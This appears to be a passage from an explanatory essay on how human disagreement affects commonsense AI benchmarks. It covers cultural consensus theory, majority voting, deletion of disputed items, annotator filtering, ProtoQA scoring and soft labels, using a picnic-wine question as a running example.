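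This test is quite forgiving. For two groups of equal size, with chance ignored, the ratio is (1 − f) ÷ f as long as f is no more than half. In this table, everyone has a knowledge level of 0.8:

| Questions with opposite answers | Multiplier (1 − 2f) | Product within a group | Product across groups | Ratio of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 4 |
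| 25% | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |

Two halves of a population could give opposite answers to up to a quarter of the questions and still count as one culture. In TG-CSR's vacation set, a quarter would be about 80 of the 331 question-answer pairs.

A small minority is even harder to detect. If a tenth of the people hold opposite answers to 30% of the questions, the ratio is about 11. The method would also make the minority look ignorant, putting their average knowledge level at about 0.35, although they know their own group's answers as well as everyone else knows theirs. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, acknowledge that counting large eigenvalues can miss a culture that is small or very similar to another.

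The ratio can also suggest overwhelming consensus when disagreement is extreme. *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) applied the test to 19 US Senate votes of interest to trade unions. The first eigenvalue was 25 times the second, but more than half of the senators had negative levels because the main dimension was the divide between the parties.

### Too few questions or too few people

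With few questions, luck strongly affects how often two people's answers match. If the true product for two people is 0.40, an estimate from 20 yes-or-no questions has a standard error of about 0.2. *Consensus Analysis's Undiscussed Sampling Issue* (Gatewood, 2014) simulated 30 people who each knew about half of the answers. As the number of questions increased from 6 to 30, the eigenvalue ratio rose almost in a straight line, although nobody had become more knowledgeable. Gatewood recommends at least about 30 questions, or 53 yes-or-no questions by a more cautious calculation. He also prefers to measure consensus by the average knowledge level instead of the ratio, because the average hardly changed with the number of questions. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers another alternative to the ratio.

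According to Romney and colleagues, nine people with an average knowledge level of 0.7 are enough to settle 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence, while 23 are needed if the average is 0.5. But these figures assume that everyone belongs to one culture. Nine people from the same office may settle every question confidently because the group includes no one who would have answered differently.

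Romney and colleagues note that the average correlation between people is roughly the square of their average knowledge level. If we treat alpha, which was between 0.61 and 0.68 for the six TG-CSR annotators, as an estimate of that correlation, their average knowledge level was about 0.8. That suggests they largely shared a set of answers, but they could easily still have split into two groups on questions like the one about wine.

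### Hot and cold medicines in Guatemala

Data from a Guatemalan town show what the theory can miss. In the early 1980s, Weller asked 24 women there which of 27 diseases were contagious, and asked 23 of them which needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, a distinction common in Latin American folk medicine.

The women largely agreed about contagion. One dimension explained 69% of the variation, the next explained 8%, and the average knowledge level was 0.82. For hot and cold medicines, the first two dimensions explained 23% and 20%, and 11 women had negative values. Romney and colleagues concluded that the women had no coherent set of shared beliefs about these medicines.

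Mueller and Veinott reanalysed the same answers with a method that sorts people by similarity of views, and found two groups that agreed about the treatment of 13 diseases and disagreed about the other 14. For those 14, one group tended to choose hot medicines for contagious illnesses and cold ones for the rest, and the other group did the reverse. If the groups gave opposite answers on all 14, f would be 52% and the multiplier close to zero. Two groups of similar size would then produce two dimensions of nearly equal strength, like those the 1986 analysis found.

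Group membership was also related to age and number of children, though Mueller and Veinott don't report how strongly. This is a rare case in which researchers found two rival sets of everyday beliefs and linked them to age. The evidence is modest because the sample was only 23 people and the groups came from the same answers they are supposed to explain. Romney and colleagues had also analyzed the 12 women with positive values separately and found no single culture among them.

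Later models allow for several cultures from the start. The one by Anders and colleagues handles answers on a continuous scale, and in simulations it could recover groups with as few as six members who answered 30 questions. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) does the same for ordered ratings, such as the 1-to-4 scale in TG-CSR. The version in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) doesn't need the number of cultures in advance. It also uses a neural network's representation of each item, so that answers about one item help to predict answers about similar ones. This is useful when each person has answered only a few questions, as is usual with benchmarks.

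The models by Anders and colleagues and by Gürkan and Suchow assign each person to exactly one culture. This fits rival political parties better than it fits most of everyday life. A woman may share her views on wine with other Muslims, on tipping with other Londoners, and on packing with her sister.

### Telling culture from habit

Consensus theory suggests a way to tell cultural differences from personal ones. If the people who object to wine at a picnic also agree with each other on many other questions, they probably share a culture or something like it. If the people who agree about wine disagree about shoes, and those who agree about shoes disagree about breakfast, the differences look more like personal habits. This method can't classify a single disputed question without the same people's answers to other questions.

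The theory does not account for personal habits, however. If a group has no shared view on what to pack first, the theory treats a member who always packs shoes first as someone who doesn't know the answer and is guessing. Romney and colleagues excluded "idiosyncratic preferences" and said that such data needed other kinds of models.

Asking people the same question again would separate habit from ignorance. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which James Boster walked Aguaruna villagers through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc, a root crop. Those who agreed most with other people also agreed most with their own earlier answers, so those who disagreed with others seem mostly to have been unsure. With suitcases, some people would probably give the same answer every time even though nobody else agrees with them.

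AI researchers have begun to apply the theory to language models, but its assumption that answers are independent is hard to defend there. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, gave ten models questions from the World Values Survey in prompts that each named one of ten countries. In the five more ethnically diverse countries, the models' answers were on average more uniform than people's on 10 of 12 topics. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports the eigenvalue test for panels of four simulated people per country. All 20 countries passed with each of two models, and the median ratio was above 22. However, the same model, trained on the same text, produces the answers of all four simulated people, so their agreement is poor evidence that the people they imitate agree.

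### "A drink" instead of "a soda"

If commonsense lies in more general answers, "a fruit" would also be a better option than "strawberries". Santos and colleagues said this idea needed to be tested with experiments.

Part of the result follows from logic alone. People will accept "a drink" as a good thing to bring to a picnic if they accept at least one kind of drink. Anyone who accepts wine will therefore accept "a drink", and so will people who reject wine but like lemonade. Acceptance can rise even if no two people would bring the same drink. If one person would bring only wine, another only soda and a third only water, each of these drinks is accepted by one person, but all three people accept "a drink".

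A question with a more general answer rules out less. If the answer is "a drink", a bottle of whisky qualifies, even at a toddler's birthday picnic. The coin question from Ghana has the same problem. Ghanaians and Americans could agree on "a container" instead of a susu box or a piggy bank, but that would also cover the asanka, the grinding bowl that was a wrong answer.

Using a more general word doesn't always increase agreement. "Alcohol" is more general than "wine", but people who object to wine because of the law or their religion also object to alcohol. Agreement rises sharply only when the more general word includes something that nearly everyone accepts. Even "a drink" has exceptions, since Muslims fasting for Ramadan don't drink during the day.

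In the suitcase example, the proposal works better for what to pack than for the order of packing. One traveller thinks of a raincoat and another of a sundress, but both will accept "clothes", which still excludes items such as bricks. But the general version of "pack the shoes first" is something like "pack some things before others", which excludes nothing because it describes every way of packing a suitcase.

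### Goals, conventions and preferences

How much commonsense knowledge remains after removing what is personal or cultural depends on where its rules come from. Some rules follow from what a person is trying to do and how the physical world works. Others come from a local convention, a local law, or one person's preference.

| Source of the rule | Specific rule | General version | What the general version rules out |
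|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Wrap the glass jar in a sweater | Protect fragile things | Putting the jar loose under a pair of boots |
| Convention or law | Don't take wine to this park | Follow the local rules on alcohol | Nothing, until someone finds out the rules |
| Preference | Pack the shoes first | Pack in whatever order you like | Nothing |

Only the goal constraint keeps much of its content when generalized. The general version of the preference permits anything. The general version of the law is still useful advice, and most people would probably agree with it, but it doesn't answer the question about wine without a further fact about the park.

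Changing one detail at a time can show which kind of rule is involved. If the traveller is taking the jar to be recycled as broken glass, it no longer needs wrapping, so the rule depended on the goal. If the picnic moves to a park that allows alcohol, the legal objection disappears. If the packing order changes only when someone else packs, the order was a preference.

In the picnic example, this test sorts people's reasons better than it sorts the options, because people can give "wine" the same low rating when they plan to drive home, when the park's rules forbid it or when they dislike it. The reasons for "shoes first" can also be mixed, since some people put shoes near the wheels to keep the weight at the bottom when the suitcase stands up.

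This distinction fits Barsalou's finding that students agreed much more on what belonged in a category than on which of its clear members were best. The goal seems to determine what is acceptable, and habit or local custom may help determine which acceptable thing comes first. Choosing the single best answer on a benchmark will therefore involve custom and habit more than judging whether an answer would work.

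However, culture also influences goals. What belongs in a picnic basket depends on whether the picnic is meant to feed children, impress a date or mark a religious festival. When the question doesn't state a purpose, people from different places may assume different ones.

### Is common sense itself cultural?

In his 1975 essay "Common Sense as a Cultural System", the anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued that common sense is a cultural creation, much like religion and art. He observed that people everywhere regard their own common sense as a plain view of how things are, but what seems plain differs from one society to another. If he is right, developers who try to strip away culture to reach pure commonsense are looking for something that doesn't exist.

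One of Geertz's examples comes from E. E. Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork among the Azande of central Africa. A boy hurt his foot on a tree stump, the wound festered, and he blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard told the boy he had been careless. The boy answered that he had been watching out for stumps, as everyone there does, and that cuts normally heal quickly, so something must have been different this time. Geertz treats witchcraft as part of the boy's common sense because it explains what ordinary experience leaves unexplained.

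*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) makes a related objection to benchmarks about norms and culture. Many of them treat the majority's judgment as correct, which assumes that members of a culture agree, while anthropologists regard disagreement as a normal part of cultural life. The objection applies only partly to consensus theory, because researchers who use it test whether a group shares a set of answers before calculating what those answers are. But once a group passes the test, the theory treats members who disagree with the shared answers as less knowledgeable.

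The usual reply to Geertz is that people in all cultures share a great deal of physical and practical knowledge, because mistakes about it have bad consequences. His own example supports this. The boy and Evans-Pritchard agree that stumps injure feet, that people should watch where they walk, and that small cuts usually heal. They disagree about why this cut didn't heal. Similarly, the Guatemalan women all gave the same answer about whether a disease was contagious for nine of the 27 diseases, including measles and arthritis, but there was no disease for which they all agreed on whether it needed hot or cold medicine. A mother can see measles pass from one child to another, but it is much harder for her to tell whether a hot or cold remedy helped.

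This evidence comes from one boy and one town, and it shows only that some beliefs are easier to check than others. Physical claims also scored higher than social ones in the large survey of claims, but nearly all the participants were American. *Global PIQA* had to drop very few of its culture-neutral questions, but its contributors were checking translations, not measuring how far people agreed on the answers.

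Geertz and his critics are also partly talking about different things. He was interested in what people treat as too obvious to need an argument, while his critics' reply is about what people know. A single question can involve both. In an item about drying herbs, Acquaye and colleagues found that Ghanaians favoured leaving them in the sun and Americans favoured a food dehydrator. Both methods remove the water, which anyone drying herbs needs to do, but the two groups differ on which method is obvious.

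## How disputed questions are settled, rewritten or removed

When a developer learns that people disagree about drying herbs, or about wine at a picnic, they have to decide what to do with the question. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes the usual solution as a vote among annotators, with the winning answer becoming the gold label. The outcome depends on who votes and how the developer counts the votes.

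Suppose that 60% of people accept wine at a picnic and 40% reject it. The rules that developers use treat the 40% very differently.

### Approval by a second person

A CommonsenseQA question stays in the dataset if at least one of two checkers picks its intended answer, which comes from ConceptNet. For the wine question, at least one of two random checkers will agree with the intended answer 84% of the time if it is yes and 64% of the time if it is no. Either answer can therefore easily become official, depending mostly on which was intended.

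Talmor and colleagues also required at least 75% of each writer's questions to pass this check. A writer would just meet the requirement if each checker picked the intended answer half the time. A minority view can therefore easily become the gold label for a single question, but even careful writers will lose the job if their questions regularly surprise the checkers.

### Majority votes

In Social IQa, a majority vote of five workers set the gold label for each test question. A random panel of five would accept wine about 68% of the time and the less popular answer almost a third of the time.

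Who is on the panel matters even more. Suppose the 60% comes from two groups of equal size, one in which 90% accept wine and one in which 30% do:

| Panel members from the first group | From the second group | Chance that the majority accepts wine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 99% |
| 4 | 1 | 96% |
| 3 | 2 | 86% |
| 2 | 3 | 57% |
| 1 | 4 | 32% |
| 0 | 5 | 16% |

The same question can get opposite gold labels depending on where the developer recruits annotators. A developer who recruits through one university or website could have a panel weighted four to one toward one culture or habit without knowing it.

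A larger panel makes the result more stable. If the developer draws equally from both groups, a majority will accept wine about 85% of the time on a panel of about 25 people, and about 98% of the time on a panel of about 100. But a larger panel also makes it more certain that the 40% who reject wine will be outvoted. If four-fifths of a large panel come from the second group, only 42% of its members will accept wine on average, and the label will almost always be no.

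Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, compared small panels of annotators with large ones by collecting 100 new labels for each of more than 4,600 existing items. One set of 1,532 items tests everyday explanations. In one item, Jenny leaves a window open a crack and comes home to a mess, and the reader chooses between a thief breaking in and her husband closing the window. Each item in this set originally had one label, and the new majority label differed from it on 10.6% of the items.

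The other two sets ask whether a statement follows from a short description, contradicts it or does neither. From these, the researchers chose only items on which the original five annotators had split three to two. The majority changed on 25% of the items in one set and 32% in the other. Chance could explain much of this, because with two possible answers, and every division of opinion equally common, a three-to-two vote would favour the minority view 34% of the time.

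Three of the original five annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators thought the description left this open. The new annotators had been trained, which may have taught them to read more strictly. Another item split them 50 to 50, so even a panel of 100 did not produce a majority.

It is cheaper to collect extra votes only when the first five are close. Palta and colleagues needed extra votes for 28 of the 125 items from each benchmark.

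### Averages, meetings and a second question

Averaging ratings lets a strong objection count for more than a mild one. *SI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of social intelligence in conversations, averages three annotators' scores instead of taking a majority, because the scoring is subjective. But an average hides how people disagreed. On a five-point scale, ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 average 3.4, and so do ratings of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, although the first panel is sharply divided and the second is mildly positive. If the developer then converts the average to a yes or no, the result no longer shows that anyone objected.

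Annotators can also meet to settle their disagreements. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 records of AI agents at work. They disagreed on 80 of the 360 answers and settled these in a meeting where they had to give evidence. The researchers kept the original labels and wrote down a reason for every decision, so readers can see who changed their answer and why.

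A meeting can settle a disagreement well when someone has overlooked a fact. One of the three questions was whether the agent had followed a written policy, so an annotator can point to the relevant line. There is no such document for questions about picnics, so the most persistent or most senior person may decide the answer. If nobody gives way, the developer may have to drop the question, as the TG-CSR team did with some of its pairings.

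Asking annotators a second question can replace some of this discussion. In *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026), two annotators say whether they personally accept an answer and whether they think most adults would. An annotator can then accept "wine" while doubting that most people would. However, as in the survey by Whiting and Watts, the guidelines don't specify whose views the annotators should have in mind.

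### What deletion does to a benchmark

Many developers set a minimum level of agreement and delete whatever falls short, as with the 75% rule in AMAMMERe and the four-in-five rule in INDICA. If four of five randomly chosen people must agree, the wine question has a 42% chance of being kept. In about a fifth of the cases where it is kept, its label will be "no", which is the less popular answer but will appear to have strong support.

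Deletion also removes only questions that the panel members themselves disagree on. With three people from the first group and two from the second, the wine question passes the four-in-five rule 41% of the time. With four from the first and one from the second, it passes 75% of the time. A more uniform panel therefore leaves more culturally disputed questions in the benchmark.

Now suppose the developer recruits widely and deletes every disputed question. The benchmark starts with 100 questions. On 80 of them, 95% of both groups choose the gold label. The other 20 are like the wine question, with yes as the gold label.

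| | All 100 questions | After deleting the disputed 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two random people agree | 83% | 90.5% |
| First group's average score | 94% | 95% |
| Second group's average score | 82% | 95% |

Deleting the disputed questions raises the measured agreement, although nobody has changed their mind, and removes a 12-point gap between the groups. The two groups differed sharply on a fifth of the questions the developer first wrote, but someone who saw only the finished benchmark would think they shared nearly all their everyday knowledge.

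There is a good case for deleting disputed questions, though, because a question without an agreed answer cannot fairly count against a person or an AI system. If the 20 disputed questions stay in, members of the second group lose most of the points available on them for giving answers that 70% of their own group would give. Such questions may also measure a system's ability poorly. The models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 were nearly perfect on items with high human agreement and barely better than chance on those with low agreement. A later model that did better on the low-agreement items might only have learned the preferences of the original five annotators.

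This justifies leaving disputed questions out of the score, but not discarding them. Developers can publish the deleted questions with their votes. Liang and colleagues published votes only for the norms they kept.

Developers can also report how agreement varies across items, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) does for benchmarks of software tasks. On summaries of computer code, overall alpha ranged from 0.50 to 0.75, depending on what people were rating. All three annotators gave the same score to between 30% and 64% of the items, while alpha was around zero or below on the most disputed 3% to 12%. Some of that contrast is automatic, because the researchers grouped the items by agreement. But the size of each group is still useful information that a single overall figure does not provide.

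### Dropping annotators instead of questions

Some developers remove annotators whose answers look unreliable, which can delete a minority view from every question at once. Suppose ten careful annotators come from two groups, eight from one and two from the other. The groups give opposite answers to 30% of the questions and the same answers to the rest. On average, each of the eight agrees with the other nine annotators 93% of the time, and each of the two does so 73% of the time. If the developer drops the two annotators with the lowest agreement, the whole smaller group is removed and measured agreement rises from 89% to 100%.

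Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Balancing Quality and Variation* that common filters often make this mistake. They used two datasets in which other researchers had already identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated 350 items for harmful language were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 people who answered a survey about online work were spammers.

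The three tested filters worked best when they removed very few people. Once they removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average answers moved further from those of genuine participants. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone.

Such filters are usually designed to catch spammers who answer at random. Most of the real spammers were hard to tell from other people, and the easiest ones to spot gave nearly the same answer every time. In a task where people often disagree, someone who always clicks the most common answer can look more reliable than a careful person with unusual views.

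Another filter removes people who have labelled only a few items. In the noise audit of the ComVE sentences, the researchers gradually raised the minimum number of labels per worker. Level noise eventually fell below 0.05, while pattern noise hardly changed. A minimum of ten labels excluded 63 of the 244 workers. At a minimum of 80, about a quarter of the sentences were left with fewer than two labels.

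Level noise could have fallen even if the remaining workers were no more careful than the others. If half the sentences are plausible, chance alone makes the average of ten labels vary by about 0.16 and the average of 80 labels by about 0.06. Leaving out people who labeled few sentences therefore removes the most erratic averages, but it doesn't resolve disputes over particular sentences, such as the one about the dog playing volleyball.

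Nie and colleagues used a fairer filter. They tested annotators on items where more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked those who scored below 75%. Someone who rejects wine can pass this kind of test as easily as someone who accepts it, as long as both groups agree on the test items.

### Separate questions or labels for each group

Naming a place in the question gives each group its own official answer. If the wine question names the first group's country, a panel of five people from that country will say yes 99% of the time. If it names the second group's country, a local panel will say no 84% of the time. Both labels are more reliable than the single label for the original question, which a panel would choose 68% of the time. But 30% of the second group would happily drink wine at a picnic, and their answer still counts as wrong.

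*Global PIQA* avoided many such disputes by having contributors write separate questions for each language. The guidelines called for questions whose answer an average native speaker would probably know, with one solution clearly right and the other clearly wrong. Contributors to one dataset read their questions aloud to their parents and grandparents, which was also a rare check across age groups. In a final review, contributors changed 7.3% of the official examples in the original language. This approach suits customs that follow language, but each question still has one official answer even when speakers of the same language disagree, as two Tamil speakers might about a snack.

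A developer can also keep one question and give it a different label for each group. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built a statistical model that does this while estimating how often each annotator answers carelessly. They tested it on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% from one group and 20% from another, and five labels for each of 500 items. Majority voting and four older methods recovered the larger group's answers well, but they recovered fewer of the smaller group's answers as the groups disagreed on more items. The new model recovered most answers for both groups.

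The model was still less accurate for the smaller group, mainly because it had less data from that group. With five random annotators per item, about a third of the items would have none from the smaller group. The model also requires each annotator's group as input and allows only one correct answer per group. In the picnic example, it would treat the wine drinkers' answers in the second group as mistakes. The simulation also gave each group one correct answer, so it probably overstates how well the method works.

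### ProtoQA and the game show

*ProtoQA* avoids choosing a single correct answer to each question, an idea taken from Family Feud, an American game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to a survey. Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people in the United States each of 154 new questions, including one about what people usually do before leaving for work.

Two experts separately grouped each question's answers by meaning, then settled on a final grouping. For the question about leaving for work, 43 people mentioned showering or cleaning and 30 mentioned breakfast. Smaller groups included locking the door, saying goodbye and praying.

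An AI system gives a ranked list of answers, and each answer earns one point for every person in its cluster. A second answer from the same cluster earns nothing, so "shower" and "wash" count only once. The score is the system's total as a percentage of the highest total possible with that number of answers. A system that answers "grab a shower" and "eggs and coffee" gets 73 points out of 73. If three people had mentioned praying, a system that answered "shower" and "pray" would get 46 points, or 63%.

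Unlike a majority vote, this method gives less common answers some credit and allows for people not always naming the most popular one. The top answers from another 30 people surveyed per question earned 78% of the available points on average, compared with 36% for the best model tested in 2020.

The experts still have to decide how broad each cluster is. On a picnic question, they could group wine and lemonade under "drinks" or give each its own cluster. If they group them, someone who would never drink wine can earn points for answering "wine" because other people like lemonade. The TG-CSR developers faced a similar choice between "a drink" and "a soda".

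Matching new answers to clusters is also difficult. The method the researchers recommended uses a dictionary of related words, but it missed 42% of the matches that people made. A system could therefore give a sensible answer in unusual words and score nothing.

ProtoQA also dropped any question whose eight largest clusters covered fewer than 85 of the 100 answers, which removed the questions with the most varied answers. The researchers limited the survey to the United States to match the game show, so the scores reflect what is common there.

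Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, extended the idea by comparing the distribution of a system's answers with the distribution of human answers. In their example, many people would assume that someone boiling water was making tea or cooking, but people in places where clean water is scarce may think first of killing germs. This is a good reason to collect many answers, but all their annotators were based in the United States, so the germ answer would still be rare in their data.

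ProtoQA calculates that estimating the spread of answers reliably takes about 100 answers per question when there are up to eight clusters. It paid five cents an answer, or $5 per question, while CommonsenseQA cost 33 cents per question in total. At ProtoQA's rate, collecting 100 answers to each of CommonsenseQA's 12,247 questions would cost about $61,000, compared with about $4,000 for the original benchmark.

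### Soft labels: benefits and costs

A soft label keeps the share of annotators who chose each answer. The soft label for the wine question is 60% yes and 40% no. Researchers often score a system against it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they move apart:

KL = sum over the answers of (human share × ln(human share ÷ system's share))

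Here are three systems' answers to the wine question:

| System's probability of yes | Correct by majority vote? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 0 |
| 95% | Yes | 0.56 |
| 40% | No | 0.08 |

The third system prefers the less popular answer, but it gets a much better KL score than the second because its probabilities reflect how divided people are. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that such measures test how well a system's probabilities match people's answers, not whether it makes good decisions. An assistant packing for a picnic has to take the wine or leave it, and taking it to a family that avoids alcohol may be worse than leaving it behind when someone wanted a glass.

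Most of the evidence for soft labels comes from using them instead of majority labels to train systems. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on three datasets: the statements relabelled by Nie and colleagues, emails and other texts rated for politeness, and ambiguous photographs. With soft labels, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the relabelled statements and did not clearly change on the other two datasets. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but its results show reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

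Some of the gain in such studies may come from asking people again. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected about six new labels for each of a sample of handwritten digits. They trained models on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels, which separates the benefit of soft labels from that of correcting old mistakes. Soft labels improved accuracy a little, but mainly they made the models' probabilities match people's uncertainty better on difficult images. Handwritten digits differ from commonsense questions, though, because the person who wrote a digit knows what it was meant to be.

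Soft labels seem to help in training even with six or seven annotators per item, because errors in individual labels partly cancel out over many items. They don't cancel out this way when a single question is scored. If the true share of people who choose an answer is 60%, an estimate from six people has a standard error of 20 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 has one of about five.

Adding more annotators will not correct a lopsided panel. If 90% of one group and 30% of another would answer yes, a panel with four-fifths of its members from the first group would give a soft label of 78% yes, and a panel with four-fifths from the second would give 42%. The label also does not show whether a 60–40 split comes from differences between two groups, personal taste or careless answers.

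Developers can also use soft labels for only some questions. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) scores systems against the majority answer where people largely agree and against the full spread of answers where they don't. *GrowLoop* (2026), which evaluates conversations, requires a match where annotators agree and otherwise accepts any rating within the range of reasonable human opinion. This accommodates minority views, but on a disputed yes-or-no question about wine it would accept both answers and test nothing. One careless annotator can also widen the range. If each of five people has a 9% chance of a slip, at least one will slip on about 38% of questions.

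### Which rule suits which disagreement

| Source of the disagreement | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | Test annotators on undisputed items, then take a majority of a larger panel | Removing people with unusual views |
| Ambiguous question | Discuss it, add the missing detail and collect new answers | The most forceful person chooses the detail |
| Difference between groups | Name the place or group, or keep a label for each | Overruling minorities within each group |
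| Personal habit | Keep the full spread or accept several answers | Needing many annotators, or accepting too much |
| Doubt that the question concerns commonsense | Ask separately what most people would accept, and leave it out of the score if they differ | Losing the record of the dispute |

Developers rarely know the source of a disagreement in advance, so they may have to try several of these remedies. For the wine question, they could first specify that the park allows alcohol and that all the guests are adults who are walking home. If people still disagree, comparing a dozen annotators from each group would reveal a gap as wide as 90% to 30% about four times in five, but only if the developers had recorded annotators' backgrounds and thought to compare those two groups. If annotators disagree within both groups, the most accurate label is the share who chose each answer.
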